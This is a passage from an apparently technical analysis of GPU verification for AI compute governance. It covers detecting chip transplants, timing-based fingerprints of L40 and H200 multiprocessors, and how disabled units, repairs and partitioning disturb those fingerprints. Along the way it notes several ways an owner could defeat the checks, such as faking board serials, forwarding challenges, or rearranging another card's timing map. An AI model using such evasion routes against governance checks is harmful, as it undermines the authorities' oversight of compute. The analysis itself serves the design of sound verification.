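To detect a transplant, the authority would need a record that links the GPU's key to something outside the package, such as the security controller on its board or the TPM in its server. The board's serial number, which Nvidia's management tool lists separately from the GPU's UUID, would be a poor choice because the owner can fake it. A controller with its own key would be better evidence, although the owner could leave the old board running and forward challenges to it. Legitimate repairs would also break the link, so the authority would need a way to register them.

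Failing to detect a transplant may not matter much in itself. A licence that names a building does not require the chip to stay on one board, and a distant chip does not answer faster on a different board. The danger is that an inspector sees the server left behind and concludes that the chip is still there. Scher and Thiergart suggest using security cameras to ensure that declared chips do not leave a data centre, and these might catch someone carrying the chip out.

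### Disabled units and divided GPUs

A chip's fingerprint may depend heavily on which multiprocessors the factory switched off. Alpay and Başaran trained a program to recognise individual multiprocessors on one L40 by their delays. When they tried it on a second L40, it was never right, although guessing would have been right 0.7% of the time. A program trained on the second card was right 98.6% of the time.

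A score below chance suggests that something shifted the whole pattern, possibly the numbering. If the two cards have different multiprocessors switched off, the same number may refer to different positions on the chip. Position matters a great deal. On the first L40, multiprocessors whose numbers differed by 72 had almost identical delays, which fits a chip with two matching halves. If renumbering explains most of the difference between the cards, an owner could measure any L40, rearrange the results, and get close to the enrolled card's map. Alpay and Başaran could test this by lining up the two maps by position instead of number. The same test on H200s would show how much the race's outcome depends on variations that an owner cannot look up.

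If a memory channel develops a fault after enrolment and Nvidia's repair process disables it, the H200 keeps its key, but memory traffic may take different routes and change the outcome of the race. The authority would then have to establish by other means that the chip was the original and enrol it again.

Cloud companies can also divide an H200 into as many as seven partitions for different customers. A program inside one partition can use only the multiprocessors assigned to it, so its result would not match a record made on the whole chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* notes more generally that virtualisation hides low-level measurements of a GPU. The authority could enrol every permitted layout, but this would multiply the enrolment time. It could instead require the owner to remove the partitions for each three-second check, but on a busy machine this would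 interrupt up to seven customers' jobs.
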